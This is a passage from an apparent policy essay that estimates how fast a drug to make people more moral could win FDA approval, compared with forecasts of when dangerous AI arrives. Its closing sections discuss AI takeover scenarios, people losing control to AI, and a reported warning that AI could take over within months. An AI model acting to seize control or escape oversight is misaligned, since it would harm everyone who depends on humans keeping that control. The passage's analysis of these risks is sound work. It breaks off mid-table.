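The FDA is likely to tolerate less risk in a preventive medicine that healthy people may take. It also lists circumstances in which it may accept a drug with serious risks, but few of them would help a moral enhancer get approved. For example, it may accept such a drug if users can tell early whether it works and stop if it does not, but people taking a moral enhancer would find that difficult. It may also do so if the maker can identify the people most likely to benefit, but researchers cannot yet do this reliably for oxytocin.

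Small trials cannot rule out rare side effects. If none of *n* people who take a drug suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about

**3 ÷ n,**

with 95 per cent confidence. Under international guidelines, a company developing a long-term drug for a condition that does not threaten life usually gives it to about 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a full year. If none of the 1,500 suffered liver failure, the true rate could still be 1 in 500. At that rate, a million healthy users would include 2,000 people with liver failure. And for harms that appear only after a year's use, the evidence from 100 people would be compatible with a rate of 3 per cent.

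The sponsor would need to treat 30,000 people to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. If it recruited 1,000 of them a month and treated each for a year, the study would take three and a half years. A placebo group would make the study larger. The guidelines call for more data when a drug has only a small benefit or helps only a few of those who take it, as some preventive drugs for healthy people do. A moral enhancer might fit both descriptions.

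A sponsor could argue that a moral enhancer resembles a vaccine, since both protect people who have not taken them. The FDA does sometimes consider a drug's effects on others, for example when it could affect the spread of an infection. But a vaccine usually also protects the person who takes it, and researchers can count the infections it prevents, whereas nobody could count the catastrophes a moral enhancer had prevented. Effects on others could also count against the sponsor, because when the FDA reviews a controlled drug such as MDMA, it considers the potential harm from misuse, including harm to people who were never prescribed the drug.

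### The detour through a disorder of aggression

A sponsor that wanted to avoid these problems would probably choose an existing diagnosis. The most obvious is intermittent explosive disorder, in which a person has repeated outbursts out of proportion to any provocation. Other possible choices are antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, which doctors diagnose in children who persistently harm others or break rules. The sponsor of a trial like ReINVEST would have to choose a diagnosis in this way, because domestic violence is a crime and not a diagnosis.

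The FDA has approved drugs for aggressive behaviour when it is a symptom of another condition. In 2006 it approved the antipsychotic risperidone for irritability, including aggression, in autistic children, and in 2023 it approved a related drug for agitation in people with Alzheimer's disease. These drugs make people calmer, but there is little reason to think they make anyone more altruistic.

Supernus Pharmaceuticals tried to get a drug approved for aggression itself. It tested molindone, an antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed since the 1970s, in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who were impulsively aggressive. Supernus had a known drug, a recognised diagnosis and a form of behaviour that parents could easily observe, yet its first Phase 3 trial failed in 2019, seven years after it announced encouraging Phase 2 results.

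If a sponsor did succeed, healthy people could obtain the drug off-label. *Biomedical Enhancements*, in Issues in Science and Technology, expects that the FDA will have approved many enhancement drugs for medical purposes, and that people will use them off-label for enhancement. This has already happened with drugs that improve concentration. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, healthy people increasingly use methylphenidate, which doctors prescribe for ADHD, and modafinil, which they prescribe for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day.

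The FDA approved modafinil in 1998. In an informal online poll by the journal *Nature* ten years later, about one in five of the 1,400 respondents said they had taken methylphenidate, modafinil or a beta blocker to improve their concentration or memory. The respondents were probably unusually interested in the subject, but the poll suggests that an enhancement drug can become fairly common among educated professionals within ten years of approval, without official encouragement.

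A moral enhancer would probably spread more slowly than modafinil, because more of its benefit would go to other people, whereas someone who takes modafinil to finish a report benefits personally. Companies also generally may not advertise a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved. If many people believed that a drug made them more moral but the evidence showed otherwise, the FDA could require the label to say there was no evidence that it did.

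Off-label use can also continue for decades without anyone finding out whether it works. More than twenty years after modafinil's approval, Ricci (2020), in *Pharmacological Human Enhancement*, called the benefits of methylphenidate and modafinil for healthy people dubious, and *The Psychonauts' World of Cognitive Enhancers* described the long-term safety and effectiveness of such drugs in healthy people as still unclear. A moral enhancer would be harder to evaluate, because moral conduct is much harder to measure than concentration.

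Getting a new drug approved for a psychiatric illness first would take at least as long as any other psychiatric approval, and off-label use would then take years to spread. Propranolol and SSRIs are already approved, so an American doctor could prescribe either today to a patient who wanted to be a better person, but could not honestly say that it would help.

### Repurposing a drug already on the market

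The quickest way to get proper evidence is one large trial of an existing drug. The estimate below assumes that earlier research has settled the dose and the outcome to measure, and that the FDA will accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. It assumes the trial needs 1,200 people, about the number needed to test whether sertraline reduces domestic violence. It also assumes that the sponsor recruits 50 people a month, about seven times ReINVEST's rate, and follows each for a year.

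| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Agree the design with the FDA, find the money and open the trial sites | 12 months |
| Recruit 1,200 people | 24 months |
| Follow the last person to join | 12 months |
| Analyse the results and prepare the application | 6 months |
| Standard review | 10 months |
| **Total** | **64 months, or 5.3 years** |

This is less than half the 13.5 years that Paul and colleagues' figures give for a new drug, because the sponsor skips discovery, animal work and the first two phases of human trials. But every candidate drug would first need a Phase 2 trial as a moral enhancer. A Phase 2 trial takes about 2.5 years on average, which raises the total to 7.8 years.

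The estimate also depends heavily on how common the misconduct is. To study serious wrongdoing that only 2 per cent of an untreated group would commit, the sponsor would need about 9,600 people. Recruiting them would take 16 years at 50 a month, or two years at 400 a month.

A sponsor that did not care about official approval could publish its results and rely on doctors to prescribe the drug off-label. This would take about 4.3 years, assuming that half of the six months after the trial is for analysis and the other half is for the application, which the sponsor would skip. The sponsor could not advertise the drug for moral improvement, but a government or professional body could recommend it.

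US law offers some help with getting an old drug approved for a new use. When acceptable safety data already exist, the FDA may review summaries of the evidence for some new uses instead of reanalysing every result. Under the statute in GovInfo, a company that pays for new trials can also get three years of exclusivity, during which the FDA will not approve a rival's version for the same use based on those trials. But exclusivity is worth little for a drug like propranolol, because doctors could still prescribe the cheap generic tablets for any purpose. A government or charity would therefore probably have to pay for the trial, and ReINVEST shows how long a trial can take when its funding is uncertain.

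### Breakthrough designation and priority review

The FDA's usual ways of speeding up a drug are for serious diseases and unmet needs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. A sponsor would have trouble qualifying with a drug meant only to make healthy people kinder, but might succeed by first seeking approval to treat a serious disorder.

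Breakthrough designation can shorten the trial stage, because the FDA's extra advice can keep a sponsor from running a trial the agency will later reject. To qualify, the sponsor must show early evidence in patients that its drug may be substantially better than existing treatments. In Wong and colleagues' data, drugs that used at least one expedited programme reached filing 1.2 years sooner than the others. Breakthrough designation alone probably saves less, because the figure covers several programmes and the drugs that qualify may be better to begin with. The designation also doesn't make up for a drug that doesn't work, as with balovaptan, or a sponsor that ignores the advice, as with MDMA.

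Accelerated approval could shorten the trials much more. It allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious condition based on the drug's effect on a surrogate, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The sponsor then continues to study the benefit itself. If regulators accepted generosity in a laboratory game as a surrogate for moral conduct, a trial might take weeks instead of a year. But no one has shown that a drug that makes people more generous in a game also makes them behave better outside it.

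Rolling review allows a company to submit each part of its application as soon as that part is ready. FDA staff can start reading early, but the official review period starts only when the last part arrives. This might save a few weeks or months, depending on how early the company finishes the other parts.

Priority review reduces the FDA's target for reviewing an application from ten months to six. For a drug with an entirely new active ingredient, the FDA starts counting after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the targets are twelve and eight months from submission. For an ingredient the agency has approved before, it counts from submission. Either way, priority review saves four months, after all the trials have finished.

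### The national priority voucher

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme to review chosen drugs in one to two months. The FDA's usual targets range from 6 to 12 months after submission, according to *FDA’s New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed* (Tobolowsky, Butler and Livornese, 2025). In the pilot, staff begin reading parts of the application early, and a panel that includes senior officials then discusses the whole case. The standard for approval stays the same, according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

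To qualify for a national priority voucher, a drug has to serve at least one of five national priorities, which include responding to public health crises and producing innovative treatments. A sympathetic commissioner might decide that a moral enhancer serves either of these. Mondaq's *FDA Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Aims to Streamline Some Drug Reviews* reports that a drug can qualify at any stage of development. But a sponsor that received a voucher during Phase 1 would still have to run Phases 2 and 3 before using it.

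McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and has approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. But not every fast approval was due to the voucher. The pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, for example, took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs do under the existing system.

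Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the programme. Liu (2026) also reports, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the agency has quietly shelved it. The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Marty Makary, the commissioner who created them, left in May, and one source told Reuters that companies can still apply but their applications do not advance. The US health department disputes that the programme has been shelved and says the pilot is continuing while the FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June. The FDA said in its *FAQs* this summer that it was concentrating on existing vouchers but might award more.

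Even if the department is right, a sponsor starting now should not count on a voucher in the 2030s. The programme depends on whoever runs the FDA, which has had no permanent commissioner since May. *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the White House has withdrawn its latest nominee, Heidi Overton, so a Congress under Democratic control will probably have to approve the next one. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA office that reviews new drugs, has also criticised the voucher, calling its one-to-two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*.

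A voucher would do little to speed up a moral enhancer's approval. Cutting the review from ten months to two would save eight months, and cutting it from twelve months to one would save eleven, so a ten-year timetable would still take more than nine years. Compass spent 8.3 years on psilocybin before its review could begin, and even instant approval would not have shortened that time.

### Emergency authorisation

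The Covid-19 vaccines are the usual example of how quickly companies can develop a medicine in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine reached the American public eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence |
| April 2020 | First volunteers receive a candidate vaccine |
| 27 July 2020 | The main efficacy trial begins |
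| 9 November 2020 | The companies announce that the vaccine works |
| 20 November 2020 | They apply for emergency authorisation |
| 11 December 2020 | The FDA authorises the vaccine |
| 23 August 2021 | The FDA gives full approval |

The three-week review accounted for only a small part of the time saved. The companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Scientists had also been studying related coronaviruses and this type of vaccine for years.

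Money could buy some of this speed for a moral enhancer, but it couldn't make the trial as easy. More than 43,000 people joined the vaccine trial, and Covid-19 was so common that 170 of them caught it in less than four months, 162 on placebo and 8 on the vaccine. That 95 per cent reduction would have been convincing with far fewer cases. The 9,600-person trial of serious wrongdoing would record a similar number of cases, about 157, but over a full year. It would need all of them because it would be designed to detect a reduction of about a third.

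The legal conditions are a bigger obstacle. Congress wrote the emergency law with attacks and epidemics in mind.

| Legal condition | Could a moral enhancer meet it? |
|---|---|
| The government has identified an emergency or threat involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent | Not for AI, which is none of these. Possibly for an engineered virus |
| The agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition | Yes for a virus, no for AI |
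| It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective in diagnosing, treating or preventing that disease or condition | Very doubtful, because the drug would act on a possible attacker and not on the disease |
| The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks | Possibly, for an old drug with a good safety record |
| There is no adequate, approved and available alternative | Probably |

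A slightly wider version of the first condition covers threats to the armed forces, but it still requires an agent that endangers soldiers' lives. The FDA would be unlikely to accept an argument, which a lawyer might make, that a drug "prevents" a disease if it stops a terrorist from releasing the virus. That argument would not apply to an AI system that pursued the wrong goals. Civilians must also be free to refuse a product under emergency authorisation, so this route would not suit the compulsory programme that Persson and Savulescu proposed in 2008.

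Congress could change the law to let the FDA authorise a moral enhancer under the emergency standard, which only requires the agency to find it reasonable to believe that a product may work. A sponsor with an existing drug could then apply after one convincing Phase 2 trial, about three years after starting. This would save almost five of the 7.8 years, far more than a faster review. But the government would be giving a drug to healthy people on weak evidence, and it would have to persuade Congress to permit this for a danger that some members might not believe in.

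### Stimulation devices and other consumer products

A company that sold a brain-stimulation headset to the public might avoid premarket review altogether. Several American companies have sold headsets that pass a weak current through the scalp, advertising them for concentration, gaming or sport without claiming to treat an illness. The FDA generally leaves low-risk "wellness" products alone, but its policy gives a stimulator that claims to improve memory as an example of a product too risky to qualify. A headset that claimed to improve generosity would presumably be too risky as well, but the agency has rarely acted against companies that sell these headsets.

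European rules are stricter. In 2022 the European Commission put brain stimulators without a medical purpose in the highest risk class for devices, so a company would need an independent assessment before selling one. The American voucher would not help, since it excludes devices.

A company would have no trials to run, so it could probably have a headset on sale in the United States within two years, but there would be very little evidence that it works. Hu, Moisa and Ruff measured generosity only while the current was on, so an official might have to wear the headset while deciding whether to release a dangerous AI system.

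Dietary supplements need no approval in the United States either. But a company generally cannot sell something as a supplement if it was first a drug, which rules out nearly all the laboratory candidates. The main exception is tryptophan, an amino acid that the body turns into serotonin. Shops already sell it, and there is no good evidence that people who buy it behave better.

### Combining the faster routes

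A sponsor could use several of these routes at once. The table applies them to a drug already on the market, with the same assumptions as the one-trial estimate.

| Plan | Time to a decision |
|---|---|
| One large trial, standard review | 5.3 years |
| One large trial, priority review | 5.0 years |
| One large trial, voucher review in two months | 4.7 years |
| One large trial with recruitment twice as fast, standard review | 4.3 years |
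| Phase 2, then one large trial, standard review | 7.8 years |
| Phase 2, then one large trial, voucher review in two months | 7.2 years |
| Phase 2 only, then emergency authorisation under a new law | About 3 years |

Recruiting participants twice as fast would save twelve months, compared with eight for the voucher. A sponsor in a hurry should therefore spend money on trial sites before lobbying for a faster review. Finding a way to measure moral conduct without following people for a year would save even more time.

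## How far AI can shorten drug development

The most serious reply to the timing objection is that AI will speed up medicine too. At some companies it has already cut the time to find and design a new drug from about three years to little more than one. But it has done much less to shorten human trials, which take up most of the development time for a known drug. If everything went right, a new moral enhancer would still take about four years to go from a finished molecule to approval. AI that could make this much shorter might also be powerful enough to open the risk window.

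### The argument for much faster medicine

The best-known version of the argument is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicts that "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", would produce the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival.

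Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half the progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend more on talent than on money or equipment. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries do not depend on one another, so a large number of AI scientists working in parallel might make them at least ten times as often. Amodei doubts that even they could do a century's work in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

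Amodei blames the slowness of trials partly on bureaucracy, but mostly on drugs that barely work. A cancer drug that extends life by a few months needs a huge trial to prove it. When a drug works very well, as the Covid-19 vaccines did, approval comes much faster, and he thinks the whole process could realistically take about a year.

A very effective drug would need a smaller trial. A drug that cut violent offending by three-quarters would need about 38 men in each group, by the same formula that gives about 210 for ReINVEST. For serious wrongdoing that 2 per cent of people would otherwise commit, the number falls from about 4,800 in each group to about 860. A sponsor recruiting 50 people a month could fill that trial in under three years instead of 16, but researchers would still have to wait to see how participants behaved.

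Amodei makes the same prediction for neuroscience. He expects 5 to 10 years of AI-accelerated research to cure or prevent most mental illness, and his list of conditions that ruin lives includes psychopathy. A cure for psychopathy would be close to a moral enhancer. If he is right, AI would solve the field's hardest scientific problem, which is that nobody knows what to change in the brain. However, the one-year estimate covers only the development of a drug that works very well. Finding such a drug for moral motives could first take much of the 5 to 10 years.

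OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes more modest claims about trials. Its *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (April 2026) calls them the real bottleneck. AI can improve a trial's design, find eligible patients and predict which treatment groups are likely to fail. The paper cites an estimate, which it links to the consultancy McKinsey, that such tools could shorten the clinical stages by more than 20 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* points out that the paper is a policy pitch, so OpenAI had little reason to choose a low figure.

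The same paper gives a good reason for doubt. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, even though DNA sequencing became a billion times better. Trials also got longer, from an average of 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. Great improvements in laboratory tools have therefore not made drug research more productive in the past. Amodei responds that AI will differ from earlier tools because it will do the biologists' own work, including choosing and directing the experiments. That may well be true of discovery, but trials will still need human participants.

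Experts disagree widely about how much difference AI will make. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts assembled by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was what share of sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with recent AI methods. The most optimistic quarter of the experts expected more than half, while the most pessimistic quarter expected less than 10 per cent.

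The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's health forecasts from June and July 2026, when it considered the subject again. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid AI progress and 85 with slow progress. The panel expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall to 500,000 by 2050 with rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million with slow progress. But many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce those deaths in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting treatment. A moral enhancer would face different obstacles after approval, but its benefits would also depend on people taking it.

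The panel may be too cautious about AI. In 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by 2030. Models had reached 94 per cent by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Still, testing whether a drug makes someone kinder for a year takes at least a year, whereas a computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem at once.

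### What AI-discovered drugs have achieved so far

By mid-October 2026 the FDA had approved no drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The table includes this finding and counts from OpenAI and, for Phase 1, from the consultancy Deloitte. The Phase 2 rate comes from a 2024 analysis in the journal *Drug Discovery Today*, summarised by IntuitionLabs.

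| Stage | Record of AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|
| Entered human trials | 75 by late 2023, of which 67 were still in trials |
| Phase 1 | 24 had finished by December 2023, 21 of them successfully (88%) |
| Phase 2 | About 40% succeeded |
| Phase 3 | None had completed it by mid-2025 |
| Approval | None by mid-October 2026 |

The Phase 1 result is impressive because, by Chancellor's figures, fewer than half of all programmes pass that stage. AI seems to be good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but these will not help patients if they act on the wrong target. The 40 per cent figure for Phase 2 probably rests on very few drugs, and IntuitionLabs describes it as in line with historical norms. Axios cites a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* that also found AI-discovered drugs failing in Phase 2 about as often as others.

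Better Phase 1 results would still help the sponsor of a new drug. If 88 per cent of candidates passed Phase 1 and the later pass rates stayed at Chancellor's averages, the likelihood of approval would rise from 6.7 to about 12 per cent. A sponsor would need six independent candidates, instead of ten, for an even chance of at least one approval. But this would not help a sponsor who started at Phase 2 with an existing drug.

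#### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a deadly disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it.

In a Phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres in those taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was short and its four groups averaged only about 18 patients each.

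Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of Phase 3 on 7 July 2026. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. It reported on 9 September that the first patient had taken a dose. Even if all 320 had joined that day, treatment would have continued until September 2027. Insilico typically takes 12 to 18 months to choose a molecule for development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, but its AI cannot shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

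#### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, may reach the market first. After 16 weeks in a Phase 3 trial, 36.5 per cent of patients taking it had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9 per cent of those taking a rival pill (Stein Gold, *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, 2026). The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review, based on Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people (HCPLive, *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?*, 2026). The FDA's decision is due in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026).

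Zasocitinib, which news outlets have called an AI-designed pill, will have taken about eleven years to get from early design work to an FDA decision. The "AI-designed" label is disputed. IntuitionLabs explains that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began the work around 2016, using physics-based computer simulations. They were also working on a known target, for which another company won approval of a drug in 2022. Zasocitinib also had an advantage that a moral enhancer would not, because doctors can see within weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared.

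### Which steps AI can shorten

Estimates of the time AI could save are much larger for laboratory work than for trials. The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 people in the drug industry, who estimated that AI could cut the time before human trials by up to 70 per cent, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*. The consultancy BCG (2025) estimates savings of 20 to 45 per cent for discovery and 10 to 20 per cent for running trials. These estimates may be too high because they come from people who work in the industry or sell advice to it.

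The table shortens Paul and colleagues' estimated average durations by 70 per cent for laboratory work and by 20 per cent for trials.

| Stage | Average without AI | With these savings |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | 5.5 years | 1.7 years |
| Phases 1 to 3 | 6.5 years | 5.2 years |
| Submission to launch | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| **Total** | **13.5 years** | **8.4 years** |

AI would save about five years, three-quarters of them before the first human trial. A sponsor that could start an existing drug at Phase 2 would save only one year, cutting the average from 6.5 years to 5.5. Most candidates for a moral enhancer are existing drugs, so a sponsor would most likely start after the stage where AI saves the most time.

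Within a trial, AI can draft the design and the paperwork, search medical records for suitable volunteers and analyse the results. But it cannot shorten a year-long course of treatment, and researchers still have to wait to see how people behave six months after their last dose. The phases also have to follow one another to some extent, because a sponsor uses the Phase 2 results to decide whether to run Phase 3 and at what dose.

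The plan for one large trial of an existing drug would take 64 months without AI. If AI halved the time needed for setup, recruitment and analysis, the total would fall to 43 months. If AI reduced those steps to nothing, the plan would still take 22 months because of the year-long follow-up and ten-month review.

### A 50-month minimum

Suppose AI has just supplied a promising new molecule. The schedule below illustrates how quickly a sponsor could get it approved by the normal route if nothing went wrong.

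| Step | Months | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work before human trials | 6 | Laboratory and animal tests find no serious problem |
| Phase 1 | 6 | Volunteers join immediately and tolerate the drug |
| Phase 2 | 12 | Six months of treatment, plus six for recruitment and analysis |
| Phase 3 | 18 | A year of treatment, plus six months for recruitment and analysis |
| Review | 8 | The FDA grants priority review and approves the drug at the first attempt |
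| **Total** | **50** | Each step begins as soon as the last one ends |

The fifty-month schedule, a little over four years, also assumes that the FDA has already accepted a way to measure moral conduct and that the first candidate works, although more than nine in ten psychiatric candidates fail. The schedule allows two and a half years for work that took Compass 8.3 years with psilocybin.

An existing drug could skip the safety work and Phase 1, and the FDA's target for a priority review would be six months instead of eight. That brings the minimum down to 36 months.

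A surrogate measure could save about as much. If researchers could tell after three months of treatment whether a drug had lastingly improved someone's conduct, Phases 2 and 3 would take nine months each, reducing the 50 months to 38. In December 2025, according to OpenAI, the FDA qualified its first AI tool for use in drug trials, which assesses liver disease. AI might one day assess character from how people write and speak, but people agree less about good character than doctors, who broadly agree on what a diseased liver looks like. Researchers would also have to follow people for a long time to show that the AI's scores predicted their conduct.

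A sponsor might save another six months by combining Phase 2 and Phase 3 in a single trial, which avoids a second round of recruitment and analysis. Insilico went directly from its small Phase 2a trial to Phase 3 in China, skipping the larger Phase 2b trial that would normally come between them, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. Skipping Phase 2b saves time if the drug works, but if it doesn't, the company finds out only after paying for a large trial, as Roche did with balovaptan.

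Simulated patients could in theory save the most time. Amodei suggests that AI might produce cell models, animal models or simulations accurate enough to reduce the number of attempts needed in people. But AI would need data on how drugs change people's conduct to simulate those changes, and hardly any exist. Some investors worry that even ordinary drug design by computer doesn't account enough for differences between people. Axios reports that sceptics think the failure rate could therefore stay at around 90 per cent.

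A less ambitious idea is to replace the placebo group with records of similar people who never took the drug, which would roughly halve the number of people a sponsor had to recruit. OpenAI describes a planned trial for a rare developmental disorder that will use families' past medical records this way, with the FDA's agreement on the design. This method would be risky for testing a moral enhancer because people on a placebo often improve, as they did in ReINVEST, so a comparison with old records could make a useless drug look effective.

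Medicine can move much faster for a single patient. In early 2025 doctors and scientists developed a personalised gene-editing treatment for an infant in six months, but they did not have to show that it would work for thousands of healthy adults. To get a moral enhancer approved within the one year that Amodei suggests, a sponsor would need a drug with a large effect that appeared within weeks, and regulators willing to accept that the effect would last.

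### AI's help may arrive with the danger

The ordering problem is that AI able to transform medicine may be the same AI that opens the risk window. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says the AI that raises concerns for civilisation is the powerful AI he described in his earlier essay. On his account, rapid medical progress and the danger begin together.

Suppose that powerful AI arrives in year *A* and opens a risk window lasting *W* years. If the AI also allows a sponsor to discover, develop and spread an enhancer in *D* years, the enhancer arrives in time only if

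**A + D < A + W, or simply D < W.**

If a sponsor waits for powerful AI before starting, it makes no difference whether that AI comes in two years or in twenty. The enhancer arrives in time only if the window stays open for longer than it takes to develop and spread the enhancer. With one year of spread added to the 50-month minimum, *D* is a little over five years. The enhancer would miss a three-year window completely. In a ten-year window with the same risk each year, it would arrive with slightly less than half the risk still to come. If scientists first needed five years of AI-accelerated neuroscience to find the right target, it would miss the ten-year window too.

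Powerful AI would also speed up work that needs no human trials. In less time than it takes to test a drug, AI could help researchers design still more capable AI, so the danger would grow while the trials were running. Or it could help them find ways to make AI safe in that time, and the enhancer might no longer be needed. Another problem is that an AI that people had good reason to fear would be designing a drug to change the motives of those responsible for controlling it. A careful government would therefore want human scientists to check the drug thoroughly, which would use up some of the time that the AI had saved.

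The ordering problem is less severe if AI becomes useful for drug development before it becomes powerful. To some extent this has already happened. The systems that produced rentosertib are specialised tools that nobody expects to take over the world, although AI that is good at biology could help someone design a dangerous virus. AI may also find new uses for old drugs. OpenAI describes a patient who stopped having a severe reaction to wheat while taking dupilumab, an eczema drug. Before the finding was published, a colleague of the patient's doctor gave the details to GPT-5 Pro, an AI model, which ranked dupilumab first among the possible treatments. A similar search might find an existing drug with moral effects that nobody has noticed. Such effects would probably be harder to find, though, because doctors rarely record that a patient has become more generous, whereas they do record changes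 in symptoms such as vomiting.

A long window would also make the problem less serious, because there would be time to use the faster drug development that AI had made possible. The window could be long if governments slowed AI development just as it became dangerous, or if making AI safe took decades. Amodei assumes something like this when he predicts what could happen over 5 to 10 years if everything goes right with AI.

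A sponsor could begin now with the steps that AI is least able to shorten: agreeing with the FDA on a measure of moral conduct and following people on existing drugs for several years. If powerful AI arrived in the meantime, long-term human data would already be available for it to use.

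## Forecasts of when the AI risk window opens and closes

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. The median member of a large expert panel expects AI that outperforms most professionals to arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the two groups forecast different things and the panel answered before much of the progress of 2026. The deadline for bringing a moral enhancer into use is the closing of the risk window, rather than either of these dates. Without a deliberate slowdown, the window could close within a year or two of opening.

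### The deadline is when the window closes

A forecast of AI's arrival gives a rough date for the start of the danger. An enhancer that came into use later could still help if human decisions still affected the outcome. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes several events that people mean by "AI timelines", from the first system with a particular ability to the death of everyone on Earth. The most important one for moral enhancement is the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Mowshowitz expects people to lose that influence gradually, so they might pass the point without noticing.

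| How the window could close | What an enhancer could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Researchers find reliable ways to make advanced AI safe, and all developers use them | Little about AI, though it might reduce other risks |
| Countries agree to stop dangerous development and can enforce the agreement | Make people less inclined to break the agreement |
| People hand control to AI, or lose it bit by bit | Nothing that affects the outcome |
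| AI causes a catastrophe | Nothing, if nobody survives |

An agreement could break down, which would reopen the window. An enhancer approved in the 2040s might therefore still be valuable if the agreement had held until then.

Some of the most important decisions may come well before the window closes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. It predicts that people will face a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before the acceleration begins. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Officials deciding that quickly would have no time to start a course of treatment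 first.

Few forecasters say when the window will close, but some describe how fast events might move once AI can do AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that if events moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's speed, this progression would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. If superintelligence is the point of no return, the window would last about a year and a half at that pace.

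According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

### The case for 2027

Much of the case for 2027 depends on one investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

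The estimate is very uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check it properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

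On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to revise the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimate that AI assistance has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4 per cent, even in their most aggressive model.

They now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They used several methods to estimate its arrival date. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because it would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks.

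| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
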